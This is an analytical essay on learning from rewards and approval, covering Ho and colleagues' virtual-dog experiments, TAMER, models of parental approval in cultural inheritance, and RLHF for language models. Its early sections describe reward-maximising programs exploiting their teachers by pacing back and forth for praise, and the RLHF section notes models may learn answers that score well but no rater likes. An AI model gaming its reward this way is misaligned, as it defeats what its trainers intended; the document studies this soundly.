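If the teacher wants one press of one lever, a learner that maximises reward and a learner that reads +1 as "right action" will both press it. They can behave differently when a task takes several steps. Suppose a learner is three steps from a goal, and the teacher gives +1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back. The episode ends at the goal. With a discount of 0.95 per step, going straight there earns 1 + 0.95 + 0.95², or about 2.85. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + …, or about 10.3. The reward-maximising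 learner can do slightly better still, at about 10.7, by walking to within one step of the goal and then stepping back and forth there. The learner that reads +1 as "right action" takes three steps forward and finishes.

A positive reward cycle is a series of actions that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain in reward. The problem is well known in reinforcement learning, and the teacher can avoid it by changing the feedback.

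| Teacher's feedback | Going straight to the goal earns | Stepping forward and back for ever earns | What the action-signalling learner can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 forward, 0 back | 2.85 | 10.3 | Every forward step is right |
| +1 forward, −1 back | 2.85 | 0.51 | Every forward step is right and every backward step is wrong |
| +1 for the step into the goal, 0 otherwise | 0.90 | 0 | The last step is right |

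The loop also depends on how much the learner cares about later rewards. Under the feedback in the table's first row, a learner one step from the goal gets a total discounted reward of 1 for going in and γ/(1 − γ²) for turning back, so it goes in if its discount factor γ is below about 0.62. A reward-maximiser this short-sighted behaves just like the learner that reads rewards as signals.

### Training a virtual dog

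If people expect a learner to try to collect rewards, they should avoid rewarding it for going somewhere and coming back. Ho, Littman and colleagues tested this with a game in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015). A cartoon dog starts in the bottom left corner of a grid of nine tiles and has to reach a house in the top right corner. The path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden that the dog must avoid.

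Thirty-nine people recruited online watched 24 different dogs each take a single step, and together the steps covered every possible move on the grid. After each step, the participants set a slider anywhere from "a mild but uncomfortable shock" (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to "a few delicious treats" (+1).

Ho and colleagues then added up the rewards a dog would have received for walking up the path, turning down through the garden and returning to the start. The total for this six-step round trip averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A teacher who praised right moves and scolded wrong ones would give four praises and two scoldings on this trip. When Ho and colleagues asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, 35 of the 39 said it would.

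In the 2019 paper's analysis of the same data, 15 people gave feedback like that of an action-signalling teacher, who rewards correct moves and punishes incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could have earned praise by pacing up and down the path. Neither theory predicted this pattern. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or expected dogs to think in terms of path and garden.

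One possible problem with the game is that biscuits and shocks look like incentives, while praise and scolding are already forms of communication. The 2019 paper therefore includes a version in which 40 people could use only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and another 40 could use only words of varying severity. Thirty-six people in the first group and 35 in the second created at least one profitable loop, so the kind of reward seems to have made little difference.

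People might stop rewarding loops once a dog has learned its task. In the second experiment of 2015, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days, unaware that the researchers had programmed its progress in advance. On the last day the dog walked the six-step loop, and people still gave it +0.67 on average. In a longer version with 41 people, reported in the 2019 paper, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. People then gave it about +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero.

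The longer version fits the communication theory less well than the others. Ho and colleagues point out that people kept rewarding the correct steps, and that a teacher worried about loops could easily have kept this one from yielding a net reward. But people clearly reduced their rewards as the dog improved, which neither simple model explains.

### Learners that exploited their teachers

In the last three experiments, with 180 people each, the learners actually learned from the feedback. Each person trained one of six programs for ten game days of up to ten steps. Four programs were reward-maximisers, of which two learned by trial and error and two planned ahead with a map of the grid. The other two programs were action-signalling learners, one of which began by treating all 2,592 possible target behaviours as equally likely.

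People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but they were far more successful at getting the action-signalling learners into the house. The reward-maximisers often stayed outside and collected praise. The results were similar when the programs stopped making occasional random moves, and when the learner was a muddy four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet.

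The reward-maximisers could learn the task. In simulations, all six programs learned it from an artificial teacher that punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path and gave a large reward at the house. Human teachers didn't switch to a similar scheme. They cut their rewards for correct steps no faster for reward-maximisers than for action-signalling learners, and in the first of the three experiments they gave the planning programs slightly more reward than the trial-and-error ones. People were worse at teaching the planning programs, which were better at collecting reward.

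### What the loops say about teachers, dogs and children

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments mainly to communicate. The evidence that people don't plan for a far-sighted reward-maximiser seems strong to me. It is less clear that they are communicating, because a teacher could think of a biscuit as an incentive and fail to foresee the loop. Ho and colleagues note that people who understand reinforcement learning often make this mistake. The last three experiments partly answer the objection, since people kept rewarding dogs that were visibly going back and forth. But some teachers may have noticed a problem without knowing how to fix it.

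People may instead expect dogs to care only about the next biscuit. Such a dog would be a reward-maximiser with a very low discount factor, and it would make sense to train it by rewarding every correct step. The question about scoldings and praises was meant to rule this out, but it asked whether a dog would like a whole sequence. A dog could like the sequence and still be unable to plan a route through the garden to get it.

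The experiments are also weak evidence about how real dogs and children learn. Ho and colleagues argue that both are good at maximising reward, so either people are very bad at teaching this way or dogs and children take the feedback as communication. But Fido may instead care mostly about immediate reward, or he may want to go into the house anyway, and pacing up and down takes effort. Ho and colleagues deliberately left such private motives out of their models. They also ask whether parents create loops that their children learn to exploit, but leave the question open.

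Skilled trainers avoid the problem by changing what they reward. Someone shaping a dog's behavior stops rewarding the early steps, so the dog gains nothing by going back to repeat them. The bumblebees' trainers withdrew the first drop of sugar for a similar reason. These trainers treated food as something the animal wants to collect, and their methods worked.

The two readings also overlap. Ho and colleagues concede that praise can mean "right" and a shock can mean "wrong" largely because one is pleasant and the other is not. If rewards were arbitrary signals, a teacher could equally use shocks to mean "well done".

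### The argument for special social inference

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, had already argued that evaluative feedback works best if the learner has mental abilities suited to learning from other people. Their argument depends on the difference between reward and value. Honey is rewarding in itself, while opening the honey jar is valuable because it leads to honey, so its value should fall if someone empties the jar.

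A solitary animal has to work out the value of its actions from the rewards it finds, but a teacher may already know what is valuable. Ho and colleagues say that a learner with such a teacher can *adopt* the teacher's knowledge instead of *adapting* to the teacher's rewards. It can take praise as information about the value of an action, which they call value feedback. It can also come to like what the teacher likes, which they call reward update.

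They illustrate the difference with a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to get praise, she should stop when he is no longer around. If she takes his praise to mean that sharing leads to something good, she learns nothing new when the praise stops, and she can go on sharing until she finds out what the benefit is. If she comes to enjoy sharing for its own sake, she may look for new ways to do it.

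Reading feedback this way should also let a learner generalise. Suppose a toddler climbs onto a chair, and his mother scolds him because he could get from there to the kitchen counter, where there is a knife. If he asks himself why she is cross, he may realise that he shouldn't climb onto the counter or touch the knife either, though she has never scolded him for that. He has less reason to avoid the refrigerator, which wasn't part of his plan. Similarly, a learner who knows that its teacher rewards only the best action can infer from one reward that the other actions were worse.

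To learn from this kind of teaching, Ho and colleagues say, a learner must recognise when a reward is meant as a message, infer the goals behind it, and change its tastes accordingly. They acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested these abilities with evaluative feedback, and most of their evidence comes from imitation. For example, children copy an action more faithfully when the demonstrator signals that she means to teach it.

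There is more direct evidence that the effects of praise and punishment can last. Cooke and colleagues (2011) gave children stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards stopped, these children were still eating more of it than children who had only been offered it. Rushton and Teachman (1978) used praise or scolding to influence whether boys aged eight to eleven gave away money they had won, and the effect was still there two weeks later.

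Ho and colleagues think their account explains why animals so rarely train each other with rewards and punishments. They found little firm evidence of such coaching. One study followed macaque mothers that puckered their lips at their infants, apparently to encourage them to walk over. The infants that received this signal walked significantly more than the others in only one of the study's 12 weeks. Ho and colleagues consider the cowbird's wing stroke the closest case to true coaching, but think it is confined to courtship. They suggest that other animals cannot read a teacher's intentions, so coaching would seldom be worth the effort.

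### Could ordinary learning mechanisms be enough?

The theory that rewards are messages conflicts less than it seems to with Heyes's view that general mechanisms are enough and only the input is social. Heyes excluded teaching and communication from social learning in 2012, so the theory covers cases she had set aside. Ho and colleagues also accept that associative learning can support at least some learning by observation.

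General mechanisms might also explain how people learn from praise, and they can probably account for much of the evidence on persistence. A click becomes rewarding to a dog because food follows it, and sharing might become pleasant to a child in the same way because praise follows it. Rewarded behaviour can also have benefits of its own. In Galef's account of animal traditions, social interaction introduces a behaviour and its consequences keep it going. The father's praise might only have to get his daughter to share a few times, after which her friends' responses would keep her sharing. In the vegetable study, children who ate more of the vegetable to get stickers may simply have got used to the taste.

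General mechanisms have more trouble explaining the toddler on the chair. Ordinary reward learning assigns value back to the actions that led to an outcome, but the toddler has to infer from a scolding a future danger he has never met. If a child reliably made this inference when scolded, but not when the chair merely wobbled, that would be good evidence for Ho and colleagues' view. But they offer the case as an illustration and cite no experiment with scolding that shows it.

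The scarcity of coaching among animals is also weak evidence about their ability to learn from it. Hoppitt and colleagues expect teaching to be rare whenever its disadvantages to the teacher outweigh its benefits, whatever the pupil can understand. Ho and colleagues themselves say that training by reward requires a sophisticated teacher, who must plan the rewards to avoid loops. Perhaps animals rarely coach each other because they are poor trainers. Dogs learn very well from rewards when a person trains them.

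Even if Ho and colleagues are right about people, it isn't clear how specialised the mechanism has to be. They compare learning from praise with inferring people's goals from their actions, and the same sort of Bayesian calculation describes both. Heyes could reply that this is a general ability applied to social input. Ho and colleagues would have a stronger case if a child who paid equal attention to both learned something different from a sticker given as praise than from the same sticker dispensed by a machine.

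Their experiments bear on the handler's dog in the bell example. Whether that dog is a social learner under Heyes's 2012 definition depends on whether a biscuit counts as communication. The experiments suggest that handlers mean it as a message, which would rule the dog out as a social learner even if the dog only wants the biscuit. The source criterion, which asks whether what is learned depends on what another individual knows or prefers, is easier to apply to the dog. But the loops complicate it, because a dog pacing up and down the path has learned something that depends entirely on its teacher's rewards and is not what the teacher wanted.

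### A machine that learned to predict its trainer

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, had found a simple way to avoid the loops years earlier. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) describes a program that receives no score from its task, only a person's positive or negative responses to what it does. The program uses these responses to build a model that predicts how the person would respond to each possible action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It ignores later rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before judging it. The program learned to play Tetris, a game in which players clear lines of falling blocks, and cleared about 66 lines in its third game. The best of the other learning programs in the comparison had reached only about five lines by then,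 though some of them cleared hundreds of thousands after thousands of games. TAMER can also continue without its trainer, because it chooses actions using predicted responses.

TAMER does not model what its trainer is thinking, so it is a useful test of the argument for special social inference. It maximises feedback only one step ahead, which avoids the loops in which a program repeats actions to collect more praise. Its one social assumption is that people's judgements already take account of an action's later effects. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) reported that people without technical training could teach such programs in two different tasks.

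Later researchers extended the idea by combining the predicted responses with the task's own score, or by using deep neural networks to handle more complicated tasks. Reward models also act as a learned stand-in for human judges, predicting how raters will judge a language model's answers. According to Ho and colleagues, ignoring future rewards stops a program from generalising usefully to later actions. They favour programs that treat feedback as evidence of what the teacher wants. In 2014, Loftin and colleagues built one that also allowed for differences in how people train. Some trainers mostly reward good actions and say nothing about bad ones, while others do the reverse, so the program can learn from a trainer's silence too.

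## Parental approval in models of cultural inheritance

A father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys may have learned to share because his own parents praised him for it. If she grows up to praise her children for sharing, the habit passes down the family without anyone copying anyone else. Theorists call the passing of learned behaviour, skills and values between generations cultural inheritance. Most of their models explain it by copying, but a few theorists have argued that approval is another way it happens.

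### Why most models centre on copying

Copying attracted theorists partly because it saves effort. According to *From natural theology to the extended synthesis*, a review of evolutionary theory, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman proposed that social learning spares people the trial and error that others have already gone through.

*Model 18*, from the cultural evolution researcher Alex Mesoudi's modelling tutorial, is a standard example. Individual learners study the environment for themselves. This costs them c, and they find the correct behaviour with probability p. Social learners copy a random member of the previous generation, who may be right or wrong. Suppose the correct behaviour is worth b and a fraction q of the previous generation had it. Leaving aside any cost of copying, the two types can expect to gain:

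individual learner: p × b − c

copier: q × b

Copying is worthwhile as long as enough of the previous generation was right. When the environment changes, q falls, and somebody has to study the environment again. The anthropologist Alan Rogers found that in a simple model of this kind, copying does not raise the population's average success, because copiers do well only while enough others are studying the environment.

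In models of cultural inheritance, individual learning supplies new or corrected behaviour, and copying spreads it. Castro and Toro (2004), in *The evolution of culture*, note that most models of how genes and culture evolve together treat better imitation as the main factor in human culture.

A child who learns from parental approval doesn't fit either type of learner, social or asocial. She tries things out herself, as an asocial learner does, but the previous generation judges the results. Some definitions of culture are broad enough to include this. *The evolution of social learning mechanisms and cultural phenomena in group foragers*, for example, uses "cultural phenomena" for behaviours that pass between generations "via social influences on learning", which need not involve copying.

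### Cadenas on approval as reinforcement

Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, argues that people pass on norms through approval and disapproval, which act as reinforcers and punishers. A norm here is a standard or rule that describes a regularity in behaviour. Since a grunt or a cry can express approval, people could have passed on norms before they had much language.

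Boyd and Richerson, who built many of the early models, treated reinforcement as a form of individual learning and therefore as costly. Cadenas thinks they dismissed it too quickly. Reinforcement is dangerous or unreliable when the learner has to wait for natural consequences. Someone who learns about poisonous mushrooms by eating them may die, and a farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether the seed, the weather or his technique was to blame. But a scolding only upsets a child for a while, and an experienced farmer can show displeasure at a bad technique while the learner is still using it.

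The second reason is that other people's approval is worth having. People in early foraging groups could own only what they could carry, so a good reputation may have been their most valuable asset. Natural selection therefore probably favoured those who responded to approval.

Both reasons assume that the people who approve mean well, and Cadenas admits that a farmer could deceive his pupil. The reply relies on Kim Sterelny's account of early human ancestors, who he thinks were hunting together by about 1.8 million years ago. Everyone present could see who took too much meat, and weapons made it harder for strong individuals to dominate. Parents therefore had good reason to approve when their children shared fairly. This reply is more convincing for parents, whose interests overlap heavily with their children's, than for others who might praise or scold a child.

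Cadenas also explains how approval could become rewarding without a special adaptation for it. A happy caregiver tends to bring food, warmth and touch, and an angry one tends to bring loud noises. Infants learn these correlations early and come to value a caregiver's good mood for its own sake. Miller and Dollard had explained a baby's liking for its mother's voice similarly. Castro and his co-authors, whose model comes next, seem to Cadenas to assume an evolved sensitivity to approval instead.

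The same account is meant to cover social learning strategies, which are tendencies to learn from some people or at some times rather than others. Heyes thinks most of this selectivity comes from general learning processes that direct attention, but that people also follow explicit rules, such as learning about new technology from those who grew up with it. Cadenas proposes that some of these rules are norms, which people pass on by approving of those who follow them.

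The main example is divination. The Kantu of Kalimantan, in Borneo, watch birds to decide where to sow. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has suggested that this helps them by making their choice of field random. Farmers otherwise tend to plant where a flood has just happened, because they mistakenly believe another is unlikely. According to Hong and Henrich, divination persists mostly because people believe it works. Cadenas adds that neighbours approve of those who consult the omens and discourage those who try alternatives.

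As Cadenas says, formal models and experiments are needed to determine whether approval is strong enough to sustain divination. If approval can sustain bird omens whether or not they predict floods, it could also sustain a harmful practice.

### A model of approving parents

In *Teaching and the origin of the normativity*, Castro, Castro-Nogueira and Toro (2024) simulate a population of 100 people who can acquire four behaviours. A and C are good for them, and B and D are bad. A feels good straight away, but only one person in five notices the benefit of C.

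| Behaviour | Effect | What happens when someone tries it alone | What an approving parent adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Everyone likes it and keeps it | More exact copying |
| B | Bad | Everyone dislikes it and drops it | The child is spared trying it |
| C | Good | One in five notices the benefit and keeps it; the rest drop it | The child keeps it, if the parent noticed the benefit |
| D | Bad | One in five notices the harm; everyone drops it | The child is spared trying it, if the parent noticed the harm |

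All the simulated people can imitate, innovate and drop behaviours that bring them no reward. Castro and colleagues call those who can do only these things "critical imitators". "Assessors" can also use what they have learned to approve or disapprove of what their children do.

Each behaviour has levels of complexity, from 0 (absent) up to a maximum of 5 in one scenario and 2 in the other. A child first copies a parent and then a random adult, if that adult has reached a higher level. It may then improve on what it has copied by one level. Under the standard settings:

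chance of copying a parent's level i exactly = 1 − 0.05 × i

chance of copying another adult's higher level i\* from one's own level i′ = 1 − 0.05 × (i\* − i′)

chance of improving on level i′ = 1 − 0.05 × i′

A child that fails to copy its parent exactly gets a random lower level. The children of assessors always copy their parents exactly. From the sixth to the tenth round of life, people try out what they have learned and decide what to keep. Their chance of becoming a parent is proportional to their payoff, which depends on the levels of the behaviours they still perform:

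payoff = 100 + 4 × (level of A) − 4 × (level of B) + 4 × (level of C) − 4 × (level of D)

Suppose a parent in the first scenario performs C at level 4 and has noticed that it is good. The following calculation uses these settings but leaves out copying from other adults.

A critical imitator's child copies level 4 exactly with probability 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.8. If it succeeds, it has the same chance of improving to level 5. Including the children that copy badly, the average level is about 4.3, which is worth about 17.3 points. But only one child in five will notice the benefit and keep C after the tenth round, so the average long-term gain is about 3.5 points.

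An assessor's child always reaches level 4 and improves on it with probability 0.8, so its average level is 4.8, worth 19.2 points. Because its parent approves, it keeps C for life and continues to get all 19.2 points. If it had copied perfectly but received no approval, its average gain would have been a fifth of that, about 3.8. Almost all of the difference therefore comes from keeping the behaviour rather than from copying it better.

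The simulations gave a similar result. Castro and colleagues ran populations of a single type for 1,000 rounds, and repeated each run 100 times.

| Average in the population | Critical imitators, maximum level 5 | Assessors, maximum level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of A | 4.89 | 5 |
| Level of B | 0.10 | 0 |
| Level of C | 0.39 | 5 |
| Level of D | 0.10 | 0 |
| Payoff | 120.3 | 140.0 |

Behaviour C accounts for about 18.4 of the 19.7 points between assessors and imitators. With a maximum level of 2, both types reached the top level of A without help, and assessors still led by 116.0 to 108.6. When the two types competed and children occasionally switched type by mutation, assessors rose to about 70% of the population in the first scenario and 60% in the second. Castro and colleagues attribute the imitators' survival to the high mutation rate. But that rate was only one in a thousand, which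 seems too low to sustain so many imitators against an advantage of this size. Perhaps assessors gain less when the types are mixed.

### When approval beats imitation alone

Approval helps most when a good behaviour doesn't feel good at first. Castro and colleagues give keeping quiet on a hunt as one example. If everybody noticed the benefit of C, it would be just like A. By a rough calculation from the published averages, critical imitators would then score about 138.3 in the first scenario and 115.2 in the second, and assessors would keep only a small lead.

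Teaching takes time, which could easily erase that lead. Castro and colleagues estimate that if assessors lost 10% of their fitness while their children were small, their averages would fall to 138.4 and 114.7. They would still be far ahead under the standard settings, but if the benefits of C were obvious to all, they would be practically level in the first scenario and slightly behind in the second.

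The parents in this model also have unusually good judgement. Some fail to notice that C is good or that D is bad, but none decides that D is good. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that real parents approve of arbitrary things, such as wearing earrings, so some will presumably approve of harmful ones too. In the model, a child that kept D at level 5 because of a parent's mistake would lose 20 points for life, and might approve of D in its own children.

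In an earlier model, Castro and Toro (2002, *Cultural transmission and the capacity to approve or disapprove of offspring's behaviour*) compared parents who approve and imitate with others who only imitate, only approve, or only learn for themselves. When the behaviour was harmful, parents who only approved did best. Those who did both could do better than those who only imitated, but they could also do worst of all. Castro and Toro explain that approval makes children more like their parents, which speeds up natural selection in whichever direction it is going. Approval therefore helps a family only to the extent that the parents' judgements are sound.

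### Rigoli and Lennon on how culture shapes values

If approval passes on a preference, the child has to end up wanting something it did not want before. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, ask how culture brings this about. They separate what a person knows about the results of actions from how much the person wants each result. A child who finds out that there is chocolate in the fridge has gained the first kind of knowledge. Their theory covers only how much people want results, and only results they want for their own sake.

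Rigoli and Lennon rely on two processes. One is conditioned reinforcement, which makes a click rewarding to a dog. In one experiment, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them the sugar water with a drug that made them ill, which is known to put rats off a food. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli and Lennon infer that the cue had become an end in itself, since the rats no longer had any reason to want the sugar water.

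People can also acquire such a reward by watching others. In another study, some children performed an action and then got a visual cue followed by a reward, while others only saw this happen to their peers. Both groups were later more willing to work for the cue alone than children who had neither experienced nor watched this.

The second process is imitative incentive learning, in which people adopt the goals they think others have. Offering plastic discs as prizes did not improve the performance of children aged three to five on a task until they had watched other children receive discs. Rigoli and Lennon think the children inferred that their peers wanted the discs.

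Rigoli and Lennon apply both processes to a medieval French serf. Lords punished disobedience, so a serf would come to value obedience for its own sake, partly from his own punishments and partly from tales of other people's. He would also adopt the goals of other serfs, more readily than those of nobles, who would seem too unlike him. When society changes, people's experiences of reward and punishment change, and their values follow. Imitation slows this change because most people still hold the old values. Some historians think, for instance, that the Black Death gave surviving peasants more bargaining power and that they then came to want freedom.

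Approval has no separate place in this theory, but it could enter through conditioned reinforcement. If a parent's approval has become rewarding in the way Cadenas describes, whatever regularly comes before it could become rewarding too. The evidence for this is still thin. A rat pressing a lever for a light is very different from a serf valuing obedience, and Rigoli and Lennon describe their list of the serf's experiences as hypothetical.

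The rat experiment suggests a way to study praise. An experimenter could have an adult praise children for sharing, then give the children a reason to stop caring what that adult thinks, and see whether they kept sharing.

### Approval without a demonstration

Behaviour B in the 2024 model shows how approval differs from copying. An adult assessor has tried B and dropped it, so the child never sees its parent do it and can't copy it. The parent can still pass on its dislike of B by disapproving when the child starts to explore it. This learning meets the source criterion because what the child learns depends on what its parent knows or prefers, but it fails the response criterion because the parent does not perform the action for the child to acquire.

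The good behaviours are less informative, because any parent who approves of C also performs it, and the child copies it before the parent approves. But a parent could approve of something the child has never seen. For example, a mother who can't whistle might be delighted when her son does, and he might whistle more because of it.

Castro and colleagues think that approval for the learner's benefit separates people from other primates. They contrast it with a dominant male chimpanzee that threatens a young male for approaching a female. The dominant male acts in his own interest, and the young male will approach her again when he can. The cowbirds described earlier also act in their own interest, but their responses seem to have a lasting effect on males' songs, so good intentions may matter less than Castro and colleagues suppose.

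Castro and colleagues find support in experiments with children. Three-year-olds who have learned a game will correct a puppet that plays it wrongly, and those who did not take up the action themselves object less often or not at all. Many psychologists say the children are enforcing a norm, whereas Castro and colleagues think they are teaching what they have learned. The experiments show that small children readily disapprove, but they can't show whether disapproval passes on behaviour, because a puppet can't learn. A study of five-year-olds is more relevant. Groups of three worked out their own rules for a game, and the researchers then put one experienced child with two newcomers. The experienced children firmly passed on the old rules, but they were free to explain them in words as well as to approve or disapprove, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of approval.

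Approval can act only on what a child already does. The model largely avoids this limit because the chance of improving on level 0 is 1 − 0.05 × 0 = 1, so every child can invent the simplest form of every behaviour without help, and an approving parent always has something to approve. Real skills are often harder to discover by chance. None of the untrained bumblebees in the two-step experiment opened the box, so a bee that could only approve would never have had a reason to approve.

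A parent could get round this by shaping the child's behaviour, as dog trainers do, but the parents in the model don't. Castro and colleagues assume that approval makes copying exact. They also point out that parents can guide their children only on behaviours they have already judged for themselves. A family that had lost a difficult skill could keep admiring it for generations, and approval alone would not bring it back unless a child happened to make a start on it.

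## Raters' comparisons in language model training

The parents in Castro and colleagues' model can approve only of what their children already do. People who judge a language model's answers have much the same limit. The language model writes several answers to a question, and raters, usually paid contractors, say which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to give more answers of the preferred kind, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

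### From a preference to a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, mostly written by people. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue almost any text, but continuing a web page is a different task from answering a question helpfully.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the central part of the procedure with simulated robots and Atari video games. They wanted to teach programs behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task, then watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. Nobody could watch everything the program did, so the researchers trained a second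 network to predict the contractors' choices and used its predictions as the reward. TAMER had worked in a similar way on simpler tasks. People judged less than 1% of what the program did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach the backflip.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Next, the model produced four to nine answers to each prompt, a contractor ranked them, and Ouyang and colleagues fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts without human judgements. The reward model scored these answers,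 and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a single number. Training treats the difference between two numbers as a prediction about the rater:

chance that the rater prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

loss = −ln(predicted chance of the choice the rater actually made)

If the reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first answer is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the rater prefers the first answer, and about 1.31 if the rater prefers the second. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for rater error by assuming that raters respond at random one time in ten, which would lower the 73% to about 71%.

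The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction. Chess ratings work the same way, predicting who will win from the gap between two players' ratings.

In the last step, the language model learns to maximise

score of the answer − β × ln(probability of the answer now / its probability before this step)

The second term penalizes the model for drifting from its earlier behavior. If the model has become much more likely to give an answer, that answer needs a high enough score to offset the penalty. The reward model was trained only on the kinds of answers that raters ranked, so without the penalty the language model might learn to give answers that score well but that no rater would like. Ouyang and colleagues also experimented with a third term, γ × ln(probability of a passage of ordinary text), which rewards the model for still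 predicting its pretraining text well. Without it, the model got worse at several standard language tests.

The size of β determines how much the scores matter. Leaving out the third term, the model does best when

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

Suppose the model could give only the two answers in the example, and used to give each half the time. With β at 1, it should now give the first answer 73% of the time. With β at 0.5, that rises to 88%, and with β at 0.1, the model should give the first answer almost every time.

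Each episode ends after one answer, so the model cannot collect rewards by going back and forth, as some learners did in Ho and colleagues' experiments.

### What raters do now

Developers publish little about how much raters contribute to current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a language model released in July, mentions workers who help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The company also says that training after pretraining was meant to align the model's behaviour with the values in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic wrote. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", without separating people's preferences from any that other models supplied.

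OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes data that OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals created, but doesn't mention preference ratings. OpenAI may still use them, since the summary describes the data only in general terms.

Models can also do part of the raters' job. In *RLTHF* (2025), the language model GPT-4o alone predicted people's preferences on one dataset with 74.7% accuracy. It had presumably learned much about what people like from human text and earlier training, but accuracy rose to 89.6% once people had labelled 6% of the data.

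*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses no human raters in its training loop. Each language model ranks candidate answers itself, a reward model learns from those rankings, and the same language model then trains on the reward model's scores. People influence the outcome through the rubric, a list of standards for a good answer, but the preferences come from the model being trained.

### Trial and error, communication or social learning

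Christiano and colleagues, like Ouyang and colleagues, treat their procedure as reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error. But Christiano and colleagues also say they want to "communicate complex goals" to machines, and they point out that their method can be seen as a game between a person and a robot in which the person can only state preferences. Their paper therefore contains both readings of a handler's biscuit, as a reward and as a message.

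*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) comes closer to calling a kind of language model training social. It bases its method on "social and cultural learning", citing the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of guided participation with people who know more, and compares earlier work, in which artificial agents passed skills down through generations, to human cultural evolution. But its teachers comment on the student's work in words. A comment can explain what was wrong with an answer, whereas a rater's choice only shows that another answer was better, so the case for calling training on comments social doesn't automatically apply to training on raters' choices.

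By contrast, Boyd and Richerson treated reinforcement as individual learning, and researchers who compare dog-training methods classify clicker training the same way. By their usage, a language model that learns from rater reward would presumably be an individual learner too. None of these researchers was writing about raters' comparisons, so the verdicts below are inferences from the definitions. They also stretch those definitions, which animal researchers wrote for animals.

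### A learner that never meets its raters

Under the contact criterion, learning is social if another individual or its products influenced it. A model that learns from raters is therefore a social learner, but only through the raters' products. The raters finish ranking before the reward model can score anything, and the language model never receives a ranking.

A dog could be in the same position. Suppose a handler watches videos of dogs beside a garden door and picks which behaviour deserves a biscuit. An engineer builds a feeder that predicts the handler's choices, and the feeder trains a dog the handler has never met. The feeder is a manufactured object like a lever, and levers, unlike scent marks, don't count as products here.

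The feeder seems closer to a scent mark than to a lever. If a handler with different tastes had marked the videos, the feeder would give out biscuits for different things, while a lever works the same way whoever is in the building. A reward model likewise changes when the raters' rankings change, so it carries a trace of the raters, unlike the computers that run it.

Raters' comparisons are not the only influence on a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model that had already been through pretraining and imitation, so it had tendencies before it was trained on any comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes how such tendencies can survive that training. Some of what a reward model favours may therefore come from the people who wrote the pretraining text, who are also "other individuals" even though they were not raters.

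The training also meets the persistence criterion (whether the effect remains when the other individual is gone). Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training prompts. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, although no reward model was scoring the answers during the test. Persistence is clearer here than in a dog, whose tricks tend to fade when the treats stop. This is because a language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same until someone trains it again.

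### Answers that come from human text

The simulated robot that learned a backflip is an asocial learner under the response criterion, which classifies learning by who first performed the action. Nobody showed the robot a backflip. It developed one from its own movements as contractors picked the clips they preferred.

A language model also tries out its own answers, but it first learned to write by predicting what people wrote. Almost any phrase it produces has a human precedent, even when the whole answer is new. InstructGPT then learned to imitate answers that contractors had written for its training, before anyone ranked any answers. Both stages are social learning by the response criterion, since other people produced the text first.

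Raters' comparisons come at a separate stage of training, in which the model learns which of its possible answers to favour. The model produces those answers, not the raters, so this stage is asocial by the response criterion. The model already has abilities from earlier training, just as the rats in Miller and Dollard's maze could already turn left and right. Researchers don't classify what the rats learned in the maze by how they learned to turn.

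But the classification depends on whose answers the raters judge. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate answers from Wizard-Vicuna, a model without safety filtering, and then trained seven other kinds of model on the ratings. They mainly used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferences without first fitting a reward model. A model trained on ratings of another model's answers resembles the rats that saw another rat push a joystick without getting food more than it resembles a dog that earns its own clicks.

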